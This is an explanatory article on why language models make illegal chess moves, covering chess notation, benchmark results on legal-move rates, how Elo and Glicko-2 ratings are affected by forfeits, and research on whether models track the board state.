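# Illegal chess moves and whether language models track the state of the board

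## Chess positions, legal moves and how a language model plays

Chess is a two-player board game whose rules are short, complete and public. Anyone who knows the rules and the current position can tell whether a move is legal, and so can a small computer program. A language model is a program that continues text. Chess games can be written as text, so a language model can play by writing the next move, and many play quite well. Sometimes, though, they write an illegal move, which is one the rules forbid in the current position, rather than a legal but bad move, such as one that loses the queen.

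By late 2026 the strongest general models rarely make illegal moves when they are shown the board. Older and smaller models make them often enough that researchers use chess to study what a language model keeps track of while it writes. A bad but legal move may reflect only poor strategy, which Elo ratings (estimates of playing strength based on game results) already measure. An illegal move means the player is wrong about the position or the rules, or has failed to apply the rules to the position.

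### What a position contains

The board has 64 squares, in eight columns (files, lettered a to h) and eight rows (ranks, numbered 1 to 8), so each square has a name such as e4. The placement of the pieces doesn't show whose turn it is, or whether earlier moves allow a player to castle or capture en passant.

The first of these is castling, in which the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook goes to the square the king crossed. Moving the king ends this right for the rest of the game, and moving a rook ends it on that rook's side. If White's king steps from e1 to e2 and later returns, the photograph looks the same as before, but White can no longer castle. The other right is *en passant* capture. If a pawn advances two squares on its first move and lands beside an enemy pawn, that pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move.

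Under the Laws of Chess of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), a position has repeated when the same player has the move, the same kinds of piece stand on the same squares, and every piece has the same possible moves. A position therefore consists of the placement of the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and any en passant right.

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in a given position. Each kind of piece has its own way of moving, only the knight may jump over other pieces, and no piece may land on a piece of its own colour. A move also may not leave the player's own king under attack, or "in check", so whether a move is legal can depend on enemy pieces far from the piece being moved. White has twenty legal moves at the start of the game, sixteen with pawns and four with knights.

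### Move lists, notation and FEN

Chess players write a game as a move list. Here are the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, in standard notation and then in the style that chess programs use, called UCI after the Universal Chess Interface:

```
1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5
```

Standard notation and UCI are both short because they leave the reader to keep track of the position. Standard notation gives a letter for the piece (N for knight, because K is the king, and no letter for a pawn) and the square it moves to. It usually omits the starting square, so a reader of Bb5 has to know where the bishops are to tell which one moved. UCI gives both squares but omits the piece, so a reader of f1b5 has to know that there is a bishop on f1.

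A reader can work out the position after any number of moves by applying each move in turn, because chess involves no chance and always starts from the same position. Researchers call this state tracking. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) turns it into a test for neural networks. The network receives a move list and must fill in 75 labels after every move, 64 for the squares and eleven for the side to move, the rights and two counters. One wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. The task is harder than the length of the list may suggest, because a rook that has never left a1 does not appear in the list.

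A move list determines the position, but different lists can lead to the same position. For example, the order 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 3.Bb5 also reaches the Ruy Lopez.

FEN, short for Forsyth-Edwards Notation, is a way to write down a position directly. The Scottish journalist David Forsyth devised the original in the nineteenth century, and Steven Edwards extended it for chess software; the specification *PGN-Standard* sets out the result. After 3.Bb5 the FEN line is:

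```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3
```

The first field lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The next three fields give the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights (all four) and the en passant square (none). The last two fields count half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is used for a draw rule, and full moves, which number the game. Neither count affects which moves are legal.

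A player given only a move list has to work out the current position by tracking each move, as in blindfold chess, whereas FEN gives the position directly.

### Two ways to produce a move

A conventional chess program stores the position in memory and updates it after each move. On its turn, it generates the moves its pieces could make, discards any that would leave its own king in check, and chooses among the rest. It may play badly, but barring a bug it cannot play an illegal move. *PGN-Standard* outlines a file format that stores each move as its number in the alphabetical list of legal moves, so the format cannot represent an illegal move. At the start of the game, 0 stands for Na3 and 19 for h4.

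A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer produce that reasoning in the same way.

The small network that Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained for *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* is a simple example of how a language model plays. Its vocabulary has 77 tokens, 64 of which are the names of the squares. It receives the opening moves e2e4 e7e5 as e2, e4, e7, e5, and it makes a move by outputting a departure square and then an arrival square. The researchers trained it on up to 200,000 recorded games without giving it the rules. Training lowered the sum of −log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens), which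 means it raised the probability the network gave to the moves the players actually made.

Legality enters the training only indirectly, because the recorded games contain only legal moves. The network can write any square after any other. Walker and Lyons's move encoding covers every combination of departure square, arrival square and five promotion options, which gives 64 × 64 × 5 = 20,480 codes, while only twenty moves are legal at the start of a game. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that next-token training on strong games gives a network no way to tell terrible moves from illegal ones, because neither kind appears in the games. For comparison, they also trained networks to spread probability evenly over all legal moves, which does put the distinction into the training signal.

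General-purpose models are trained on a much wider range of text, which includes some chess games, but they also produce moves by choosing tokens. A program called a harness shows the game to the model, checks its moves and sets how many retries it gets. An arbiter has a similar role in games between people. Under FIDE's rules for standard play, a player's first illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the game resumes from the position before the error. A second illegal move normally loses the game. A harness may also offer the model a list of the legal moves, but some models in the benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025) retrieved the list and then chose a move that was not on it.

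### A knight move that stops being legal

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, Black can play 3...Nd4, moving the knight from c6 to d4. The move is well known and has a name, Bird's Defence. Now suppose that Black plays the equally respectable 3...d6 instead, and White castles with 4.O-O (e1g1 in UCI). This is the board, with White's pieces in capitals and Black to move:

```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  p p p . . p p p
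6  . . n p . . . .
5  . B . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The move 4...Nd4 is illegal, even though the knight is still on c6 and d4 is still empty. White's bishop on b5 is on the same diagonal as Black's king on e8, with c6 and d7 between them. When Black had a pawn on d7, it would have shielded the king if the knight moved. Now that the pawn is on d6, only the knight blocks the bishop, so the knight is pinned, meaning that it can't move without exposing the king to check.

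A player who relies on familiar sequences can easily miss the pin. A knight jump to d4 is a familiar answer to a bishop on b5, and both of the extra moves are routine. In UCI notation they are written d7d6 e1g1, which contain no reference to the knight, the bishop or Black's king. A player who keeps track of the position can work out whether the knight may move by imagining c6 empty and following the bishop's diagonal towards the king. The same check works one move later. If Black plays 4...Bd7, the bishop blocks the diagonal, and after 5.Re1 the move 5...Nd4 is legal again.

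However, avoiding the error here would be weak evidence that a network tracks the board. The line with 3...d6 is old and common, and a network might have learned that ...Nd4 is improbable simply because it was trained on many games where that move did not follow.

### The kinds of illegal move

The examples below use the position in the diagram, with Black to move, except where they say otherwise.

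| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed text | e8q | There is no arrival square, so this is not a move |
| No such piece on the square | b8a6 | The knight left b8 on move 2 |
| Wrong movement for the piece | c6c5 | A knight cannot step one square forward |
| Blocked path | f8h6 | Black's own pawn on g7 is in the bishop's way |
| King left in check | c6d4 | The knight uncovers the bishop's attack |
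| Castling without the right | e8g8, after the king has gone to e7 and back | The right ended when the king first moved |
| En passant without the right | e5d6, after 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5 3.Nf3 h6 | White could capture this way only on move 3 |

Researchers classify a model's errors in slightly different ways. Balogh and Jelasity distinguish between moving from an empty square and moving one of the opponent's pieces (f3d4 in the diagram, where f3 holds White's knight). They also count it as an error when a model declares the game over too early.

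Malformed replies need to be counted separately from illegal moves, since they may have little to do with chess. A model that replies with a paragraph of commentary and no usable move has failed to follow the format the harness requires. *LLM CHESS* found that such replies made up 62.1% of mistakes and illegal moves 37.9%, so counting them together would overstate illegal moves more than twofold. *ChessArena* (2025), another benchmark, also reports the two separately.

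The kind of illegal move a model makes only partly shows what caused the error. Balogh and Jelasity argue that only moves from an empty square or with an enemy piece point clearly to a wrong picture of the board. The illegal 4...Nd4 could come from a wrong picture, with the pawn still on d7, or from a correct picture and a failure to check the diagonal.

Toshniwal and colleagues found that training on more games reduced some kinds of illegal move more than others. In 1,000 test cases, they gave their network the moves of a game and the departure square of the next move, and asked for an arrival square. As the training set grew from 15,000 games to 50,000 and then 200,000, moves of a kind the piece cannot make fell from 168 to 16 to 1. Moves through a blocked path fell only from 48 to 30 to 10, and moves that left the king in check from 40 to 25 to 12. It seems much easier to learn which piece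 stands on one square than to account for the rest of the board.

When the researchers asked the best-trained network to move a legally movable piece other than the one the human player had moved, the errors with the king in check rose from 12 to 49. They suggest that the network may have avoided check by imitating its training games, without having learned a general procedure. Another reason they give is that king moves, which are especially prone to this error, made up about 13% of the cases with the player's chosen piece and about a third of those with a different piece.

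### Two explanations

There are two main explanations for why a language model can play fluently but unreliably. The first is that the model matches patterns. It has learned which moves tend to follow which in recorded games, and it goes wrong when a familiar continuation does not fit the actual position. The second is that the model has a partial internal model of the game, meaning information inside the network that represents the position, changes with each move as the rules require, and helps determine the next move. Illegal moves would then occur when that information is wrong or does not affect the choice. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in ordinary games because, as Walker and Lyons note, memorised openings and common piece placements may be enough for a good score.

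## How often models move illegally and what their Elo ratings mean

The legal-move rate is the share of a player's first attempts that are legal, and it depends on the test as well as the player. Most public tests show the model the current position, so a high rate on them is not evidence that the model can track the board well from the moves alone.

The results also depend on what the harness does after an error. If the model can try again, it forfeits far fewer games at the same error rate. If an error ends the game, the model never reaches the later positions where it might have made more errors, so its legal-move rate mostly reflects its opening moves.

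### The 2024 puzzle test

In spring 2024, the search company Kagi gave ten language models the same 1,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site. Each puzzle was a single position in FEN, and the model had to reply with the best move. In Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), OpenAI's gpt-4o came first, solving 50.1% of the puzzles and giving an illegal move in 12.7%. The share of illegal moves was 18.3% for gpt-4, 46.4% for Anthropic's claude-3-opus, 68.3% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 83.2% for the open model mixtral-8x7b.

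Those models are long out of date, and the test may have counted some errors that its own prompt caused. In the sample prompt that Kagi printed, the FEN code marks Black, whose king is in check, as the side to move, but the question below it is about White's best move. A model that answered the question as worded would have written an illegal move. If this mistake was in the test itself, and not just in the published description, it inflated the illegal-move counts.

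*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a newer test from the research group Epoch AI, addresses a different problem, that models may have seen Lichess puzzles in their training data. The group used a chess engine to generate 100 positions that appear nowhere else, each with one best move. Models again receive the positions in FEN. When the test came out that December, every leading model found fewer than 40% of the best moves. An illegal move and a sensible second choice both score zero, so the scores don't show how often models move legally.

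### The Kaggle exhibition in August 2025

Google's data-science platform Kaggle opened its Game Arena, where language models play games against each other, with a three-day knockout chess tournament. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists the eight entrants. Each model had four attempts to make a legal move each turn and lost the game if all four failed.

Moonshot AI's Kimi k2 lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 in this way, each within eight moves, according to *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025). Kimi played well while it followed known openings. After that, its comments sometimes put the pieces on the wrong squares, and sometimes placed them correctly but got their movements wrong. Only one of the day's four matches had more checkmates than forfeits, so checkmate decided at most half of the sixteen games.

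Most games over the whole event ended in checkmate, according to McShane (2025) in the chess column *LLM chess*, so forfeits must have become rarer once the weakest models were out. The standard of play was still low. McShane gives a game from the final in which o3, playing White against xAI's Grok 4, left its queen open to capture on move 12. Four moves later Grok captured with its own queen, which allowed a knight to attack its king and queen at once. Both moves were legal. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reported that o3 won the final and that Grok lost its queen repeatedly.

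A knockout with four games per match is a poor way to rank players. Google said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that the lasting ranking would be based on more than a hundred games between every pair of models. The organisers later gave the number as more than 40, in a statement quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). That first list estimated o3's rating on a human scale at 1686 and Grok 4's at 1395. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, well above the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026).

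### Legal-move rates in November 2026

The fullest recent figures come from a public leaderboard on which language models play chess engines and one another. Its operator rates them with Glicko-2, a successor to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. On every turn, the harness gives the model the FEN code, a text drawing of the board, the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any reasoning the model wrote earlier. After a model's first illegal move, the harness tells it the move was illegal and allows one retry. A second illegal move loses the game, as under FIDE's rules. The count seems to cover the whole game rather than reset each move, since even forfeited games of 30 moves contain only two or three illegal moves between the two players.

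These are some of the entries as of 15 November 2026. The word in brackets is the setting for how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| gpt-6-astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| claude-fable-5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
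| gemini-3-flash-preview (medium) | 1866 | 1662 to 2069 | 27 | 97.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| gpt-5.4 (high) | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| random mover | 400 (fixed) | none | 2,003 | 100% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

Google's gemini-4-carbon had the highest rating of any language model, and about one in 500 of its first attempts was illegal. The rate was about one in 200 for OpenAI's gpt-6-astra and about one in 55 for Anthropic's claude-fable-5.2. The newest models have played few games, so small differences between them mean little. For example, gemini-4-argon at its high setting attempted no illegal moves, but it played only six games. If those games averaged 40 moves, even a model with an error rate of 1.2% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in the 240 attempts.

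Three of the models in Kagi's test also appear on this leaderboard, which gives a rough idea of how much the conditions matter.

| Model | Illegal answers to Kagi's puzzles | Illegal first attempts in games |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 18.3% | 13.1% |
| claude-3-opus | 46.4% | 14.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.3% | 52.2% |

The leaderboard's harness supplies a diagram of the board and the game's history as well as the FEN code, which may explain part of the drop. The positions also differ. Puzzles usually come from the middle of a game, whereas every leaderboard game begins from the standard starting position, and some of gpt-3.5-turbo's ended in a forfeit after two moves. Bare FEN may have given claude-3-opus particular trouble, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell.

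More reasoning usually raises the legal-move rate. With gemini-3-flash-preview, the rate rises from 92.4% at the minimal setting to 94.6% at low, 97.9% at medium and 98.3% at high. With OpenAI's gpt-5.5, it rises from 93.1% with no reasoning to 98.0% at the low setting, then falls to 96.8% at the highest. Surprisingly, the 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reaches 99.6% without writing out any reasoning.

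### From one move to a whole game

A model with a legal-move rate of 98% may still attempt an illegal move in many of its games, because each game requires a long run of legal moves. If each first attempt is legal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 40 legal first attempts in a row is *p*^40. That is 82% when *p* is 0.995 and 45% when *p* is 0.98.

A retry changes this a great deal. Suppose the harness forgives one illegal attempt per game and the second loses. A player gets through 40 moves either with no illegal attempt, which has probability *p*^40, or with exactly one. That one error can come before any of the 40 legal moves, so there are 40 ways for it to happen, each with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*^40. Adding these up gives:

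```
P(no forfeit in 40 moves) = p^40 × (1 + 40 × (1 − p))
```

A more lenient harness might allow one retry per move. A player then forfeits only if both attempts at a move are illegal. This has probability (1 − *p*)² on each move, so the chance of getting through 40 moves is (1 − (1 − *p*)²)^40.

| Legal-move rate | No retry | One retry per game | One retry per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 92% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
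| 99.5% | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 45% | 80% | 98% |
| 95% | 13% | 39% | 90% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 7% | 67% |

The last three columns give the chance of playing 40 moves without a forfeit. Under a rule like the Glicko-2 leaderboard's, a model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time would forfeit about one 40-move game in fifty, and one at 98% about one in five.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong in two ways. First, a model retries from the same position in which it made the error. If it has misread the board, it may well misread it again, even after being told that its move was illegal. The Kaggle exhibition allowed four attempts per move. If those attempts were independent, a model with a legal-move rate of 90% would forfeit only about one game in 250. Kimi k2 forfeited all four of its games within eight moves. With independent attempts, the chance of that would be only 3% even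 if half of them were illegal. Either Kimi's legal-move rate was far below that of most models of its time, or it kept failing in the same positions.

Second, errors may bunch in certain games. A model might play nine games out of ten without an illegal attempt and make one on every fifth move of the tenth. If every game lasts 40 moves, its overall legal-move rate is 98%, and the formula predicts that 45% of its games will be clean, but 90% are. Bunching would make *p*^40 underestimate the share of clean games, while repeated failures in one position make the figures in the retry columns too favorable. Readers can check for bunching if a benchmark reports both the legal-move rate and the share of clean games.

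The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the *LLM CHESS* project's public ranking, reports something close to this. Its "game duration" is the average share of the maximum game length that a model completes before errors stop the game. A score of 100% means that no game ended early because of illegal moves or other invalid actions. Because the measure also counts failures to follow the harness's instructions, the shortfall from 100% is only an upper limit on how much illegal moves shorten games.

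### How an Elo rating works

An Elo rating is a number that predicts results. Let *R* be a player's rating and *R*opp the opponent's, and count a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point. The player's expected score in one game is:

```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Ropp − R) / 400))
```

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises a player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. The Elo formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of zero therefore has no special meaning, and negative ratings are valid.

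To connect the numbers with human chess, testers include opponents whose ratings they already know and hold those ratings fixed. These opponents are the anchors. *LLM CHESS* uses an engine called Dragon, whose lowest skill level plays at about 250 on the chess.com scale, with about 125 more points for each level above it. The researchers then look for the rating at which a model's expected scores add up to the score it actually made. In symbols, they solve

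```
Σ (S_i − E_i(R)) = 0
```

for *R*, where S_i is the result of game *i* (1, ½ or 0) and E_i(R) is the expected score against that opponent.

If a model scores 27 points in 30 games against the lowest level of Dragon, which is rated 250, the formula puts the model 400 × log10(27/3), or about 382 points, above its opponent, at roughly 632. The 95% interval is about 207 points either way. A score of 15 points would give a rating of 250 with an interval of only 124 points either way, because close results are more informative than lopsided ones. No finite rating fits a model that has won or lost every game, so the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* leaves its rating blank.

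### Why ratings from different tests do not match

A rating holds only within the test that produced it, because each test has its own pool of players, anchors and rules about errors. OpenAI's o3 has received at least three ratings. In *LLM CHESS* it reached 758 at its low reasoning setting, on a scale tied to chess.com. On the Glicko-2 leaderboard, which aims to match Lichess's ratings for slow games, it is rated 1334, with an interval from 1079 to 1589. The first Kaggle list gave it an estimated human rating of 1686. These ratings come from different pools, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns against comparing Elo ratings across pools.

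Ratings based on puzzles are even less reliable. Kagi calculated an "adjusted Elo" of 1790 for gpt-4o and advised readers to treat the number with caution. A version of gpt-4o from later in 2024 is rated −53 on the Glicko-2 leaderboard after 211 games. Even for people, scores on small sets of puzzles match ratings only loosely. When Epoch AI gave players 20 of its puzzles each, those rated 2400 and 2035 both found 75% of the best moves, while one rated 2265 found 50%.

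The Glicko-2 leaderboard's ratings are better supported at the top than in the middle. Its main anchors are Eubos, a conventional engine rated 2357, and two networks from the Maia family, rated 1816 and 1628, which researchers trained to play like people of a given strength. The next anchor down is the random mover, whose rating the operator set at 400 by convention because that is the lowest Lichess allows. No anchor lies between 400 and 1628, so a rating such as gpt-5.4's 1148 depends on a chain of results between other models. At the bottom, three models are rated exactly −500, which suggests that the software has a minimum rating, although the stated rules don't include one.

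The operator also converts the higher ratings to approximate FIDE ratings, using survey data from people who have both kinds of rating. This gives about 2130 for gemini-4-carbon, 1760 for gpt-6-astra and 1650 for claude-fable-5.2, all respectable for a club player. But the ratings come from games against engines and other language models, and the operator expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

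### What forfeits do to a rating

A rating system records a forfeit as a loss, the same as a checkmate. Suppose a model plays well but forfeits 10% of its games through illegal moves, whoever the opponent is. Against a random mover rated 400, it wins all its other games and scores 90%, which implies a rating of about 780. Against the Maia network, rated 1628, it scores 50% in the games it completes and 45% overall, which implies a rating of about 1590. No single Elo rating fits both results, so the model's place on the list depends on which opponents it played.

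Something like this seems to have happened to Google's gemini-3-pro-preview, which is rated 1963 at the high reasoning setting and 623 at medium. The medium setting won 25 games and lost 9, even though a rating 1,340 points lower would suggest that it can barely play. By the Elo formula, that result fits a rating of 623 only if its opponents averaged around 450, close to the random mover. The high setting won 34 games and lost 17, which implies opponents averaging around 1840.

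The model's legal-move rate at the medium setting is 95.2%. If its games last about 20 moves, which is plausible against a random mover, it would forfeit 27% of them under the two-strike rule. It actually lost 26%, so it may have won every game it didn't forfeit. In that case, its Elo rating of 623 mostly reflects its illegal moves, and it could be much stronger in legal play.

The random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on the leaderboard. In *LLM CHESS*, a random player checkmated models without a reasoning mode in only 2.8% of games and never checkmated reasoning models, so most of those wins were probably forfeits by opponents that broke the rules.

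### Legal moves without strong play

A forfeit counts as a loss, so the rating system itself links legality and rating to some extent. The link is clear at the extremes. Every language model rated above 1600 has a legal-move rate of at least 97.9%, and every model rated below zero has a rate under 90%.

Models that play legally more often do not always have higher Elo ratings. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 at its high setting plays legally on 99.7% of first attempts and has a rating of 1148. Google's gemini-3-flash-preview at medium plays legally on 97.9%, but its rating is 1866. The intervals for the two ratings do not overlap. Under the Elo formula, the Gemini model's expected score against gpt-5.4 is 98%, although it makes illegal attempts seven times as often. OpenAI's gpt-5 at medium made no illegal attempts in 22 games, but its rating is only 1085.

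The random mover never makes an illegal move, because its program picks from the list of legal ones, but it plays terribly. Playing strength depends on which of the thirty or so legal moves a player chooses and on what the opponent can do next. A model can also be strong in most positions and unreliable in a few. The Gemini model won 22 games and lost 5. If games last 40 moves, it would be expected to lose between five and six of 27 games through the two-strike rule alone. Some of its five losses may have been ordinary checkmates, but its rating would probably be higher if it made no illegal moves.

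### A rating of 1149 and a rating of 2037

The Glicko-2 leaderboard rates Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview at 2037 on the medium setting, from 60 games, and 2178 on high, from 18. A benchmark called ChessBench reportedly rated the same model at 1149 in July 2026, which put it first. That figure comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a text about the benchmark on a York University website, written by Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A chatbot can easily make mistakes when describing someone else's data, so the ChessBench rating and ranking still need to be verified.

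If the numbers are right, the two tests must differ in something that affects some models more than others, such as the reasoning setting, the choice of opponents, the information in the prompt or the penalty for an illegal move. A scale that put every player about 900 points lower on ChessBench would not explain the results, because the order of the models changes too. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 comes second on ChessBench with 1119, 30 points behind the Gemini model, but its best rating at any setting on the Glicko-2 leaderboard is 523, about 1,500 points behind the Gemini model.

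The penalty for illegal moves could by itself change a model's rating a lot. ChessBench reports a "coherence" score, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. The Gemini model scores 0.810. Neither share can be more than 1, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If the benchmark counts every such game as a loss, a model that forfeits 19% of its games can be rated at most 252 Elo points above opponents it would otherwise always beat. Against weak opponents, that would limit the rating of even a very good player.

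*ChessBench* takes a rating of 1149 as evidence that the best language model plays like a novice or casual player, and attributes this to a failure to keep track of the board. The first claim is hard to accept because, in games from 5 March 2026 on the Glicko-2 leaderboard, gemini-3.1-pro-preview at the high setting checkmated the stronger Maia network six times, and neither side made an illegal move. That network is rated 1816, well above novice level.

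The coherence scores mostly fit the legal-move rates on the Glicko-2 leaderboard. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, the share of clean games is *p*^40, and coherence is *p* × *p*^40, or *p*^41. The Gemini model's coherence of 0.810 then implies a legal-move rate of 99.5%, the same as its Glicko-2 leaderboard figure at the medium setting. For gpt-5.4 the calculation gives 99.8%, against 99.7% on the leaderboard at the high setting, and for o3 both figures are 99.2%. Only gpt-5.5 clearly differs, with 99.7% calculated from ChessBench and between 96.8% and 98.0% on the leaderboard, depending on the reasoning setting. The 40-move length is a guess, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, both tests may well be right that the Gemini model makes about one illegal attempt in 200, even though their ratings for it are some 900 points apart.

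## Which step fails: keeping the position, finding the legal moves or choosing one

To make a good move, a player has to know where the pieces stand, work out which moves the rules allow, and pick a strong one. Each step can fail on its own. A player may see the board correctly and still overlook a pin, or know every legal move and still choose a bad one.

Researchers can tell these failures apart by changing what the model receives.

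| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| Only the moves so far | Keep the position, find the legal moves, choose one |
| The current position | Find the legal moves, choose one |
| The current position and a list of legal moves | Choose one |

If illegal moves become much rarer when the prompt includes the board, most of them probably came from losing track of the position. If they become rare only when the prompt also lists the legal moves, the model probably had trouble applying the rules. This method is rough because a model may misread the board it is given or make little use of it.

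### The same positions with and without a board

The benchmark *ChessArena* comes close to running all three conditions side by side. Its 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, played over 800 games in four modes. In bullet mode, the model is given the board and must choose a move without written reasoning. In blitz mode it may reason first, and in standard mode, which is meant for models with built-in reasoning, it must. In blindfold mode it receives only the moves, laid out as a conversation, and has to reconstruct the position.

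The researchers also tested single moves, using the same 1,000 positions in every mode, with and without a list of the legal moves. This table shows how often each model's answer was not a legal move. The two board columns come from standard mode for the first four models and from blitz mode for the other three.

| Model | Moves only | Board | Board and legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 13.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
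| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31.3% | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 55.4% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (ByteDance) | 56.4% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 27.3% | 28.4% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 22.7% | 31.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 24.7% | 35.8% | 10.2% |

The first four are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Showing them the board removed between 54% (Gemini) and 85% (o3) of their failures, so their main problem was keeping the position. Also giving them the list of legal moves removed nearly all of the rest.

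The other three models ran without extended reasoning, and giving them the board did not reduce their illegal moves. Claude and Qwen made more illegal moves with it. The researchers read the blindfold answers and found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, as if guessing. A full history of moves may help a model that plays this way more than a FEN code does, which could explain why the board did not help. Claude seemed to reconstruct the position, although it wrote very little.

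A model can lose track of the position and still make a legal move. With the board in view, 63% of o3's legal moves were among the three best according to the chess engine Stockfish, compared with 50% in blindfold mode. For Gemini, the share fell from 47% to 31%. Some of the weaker moves probably came from a wrong picture of the board and happened to be legal on the real one, so counting illegal moves understates how often a model loses track of the position.

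A list of legal moves does not replace the board either. In blindfold mode with a list, 98.4% of o3's answers were legal, almost as many as with both the board and the list. But only 46.9% were among Stockfish's top three moves, compared with 58.7% when o3 also saw the board. The list shows that a piece can go from g1 to f3, but not what is attacking f3.

### Asking for the position itself

A more direct test of state tracking is to ask the model to write down the position. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the opening moves of 10,000 Lichess games and asked it to write each resulting position in FEN. They split the games into five groups, cut off after between 5 and 50 moves.

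Counting correct squares would be a poor way to score the answers. A board that is right except for a missing king has 63 of 64 squares correct, or 98%, but nobody could play on from it. The researchers scored each answer by the moves it allows. They start from the position the model wrote, play *m* random legal moves, and check whether the same moves would be legal from the true position. The score is the share of such sequences that pass:

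```
p_m = P(a random legal sequence of m moves from the model's position
        is also legal from the true position)
```

They also defined the reverse score, which takes the legal moves in the true position and checks whether the model's board allows them. A model that left pieces off its board might do well on the first score and badly on the second, because most of the moves its board allows would be legal but many legal moves would be missing.

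With *m* = 4, GPT-4o's average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. Random boards score about 0.0008 after 5 moves. If a mismatch is equally likely at each of the four moves, a score of 0.6 means 88% of single moves carry over to the true position, and 0.015 means 35% do.

Some small errors lower the score sharply. If the model places every piece correctly but writes the wrong side to move, no sequence passes, because each one begins by moving the opponent's piece. Harang and colleagues note that a model may track the position and still fail to write it correctly in FEN, and that the wording of the prompt can change the results considerably. They also report that GPT-4o's probability of producing a legal next move stayed near one, which suggests that it could continue a game better than it could describe the board.

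*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes a stricter test from the same year, Aidan Cooper's benchmark PGN2FEN, in which a model must also turn a move list into FEN, but only an exact match counts as correct. Exact matching is simple to check and unambiguous, but a board with one misplaced pawn fails just as a mostly wrong board does. The score based on legal continuations can differ between the two.

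*ChessQA* has 3,500 questions. Its section on the rules includes tasks for each step before choosing a move: listing the pieces on a given board, listing the legal moves, and giving the new FEN after 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 further moves. The updating tasks start from a known position, so they test whether a model can apply moves correctly without having to follow a whole game.

### Why long move lists are hard

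In UCI notation, one version of the Ruy Lopez begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6. A reader can work out what now stands on c6 by tracing the moves backwards. The last move to c6 came from b5, the piece on b5 came from f1, and a bishop starts on f1. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so a piece that has moved ten times takes ten lookups.

A faster method is to write each move as a table that shows where the contents of every square came from. For e2e4, the contents of e4 came from e2, e2 is now empty, and the other squares are unchanged. Two such tables combine into one that covers both moves. If many workers combine neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on, they need only seven rounds for a game of 80 half-moves, because seven rounds can combine up to 2^7 = 128 tables. Castling and en passant complicate this a little. For example, the code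 e1g1 also moves a rook if the piece on e1 is a castling king, but not if it is a queen.

Even with this shortcut, a longer game needs more rounds. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, can process all the moves in parallel within a layer, but it has a fixed number of layers to work through before it must produce its next token. In a 2024 paper, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such transformer can track certain kinds of shuffled objects when the sequence can be arbitrarily long. One of their examples is chess written as departure and arrival squares.

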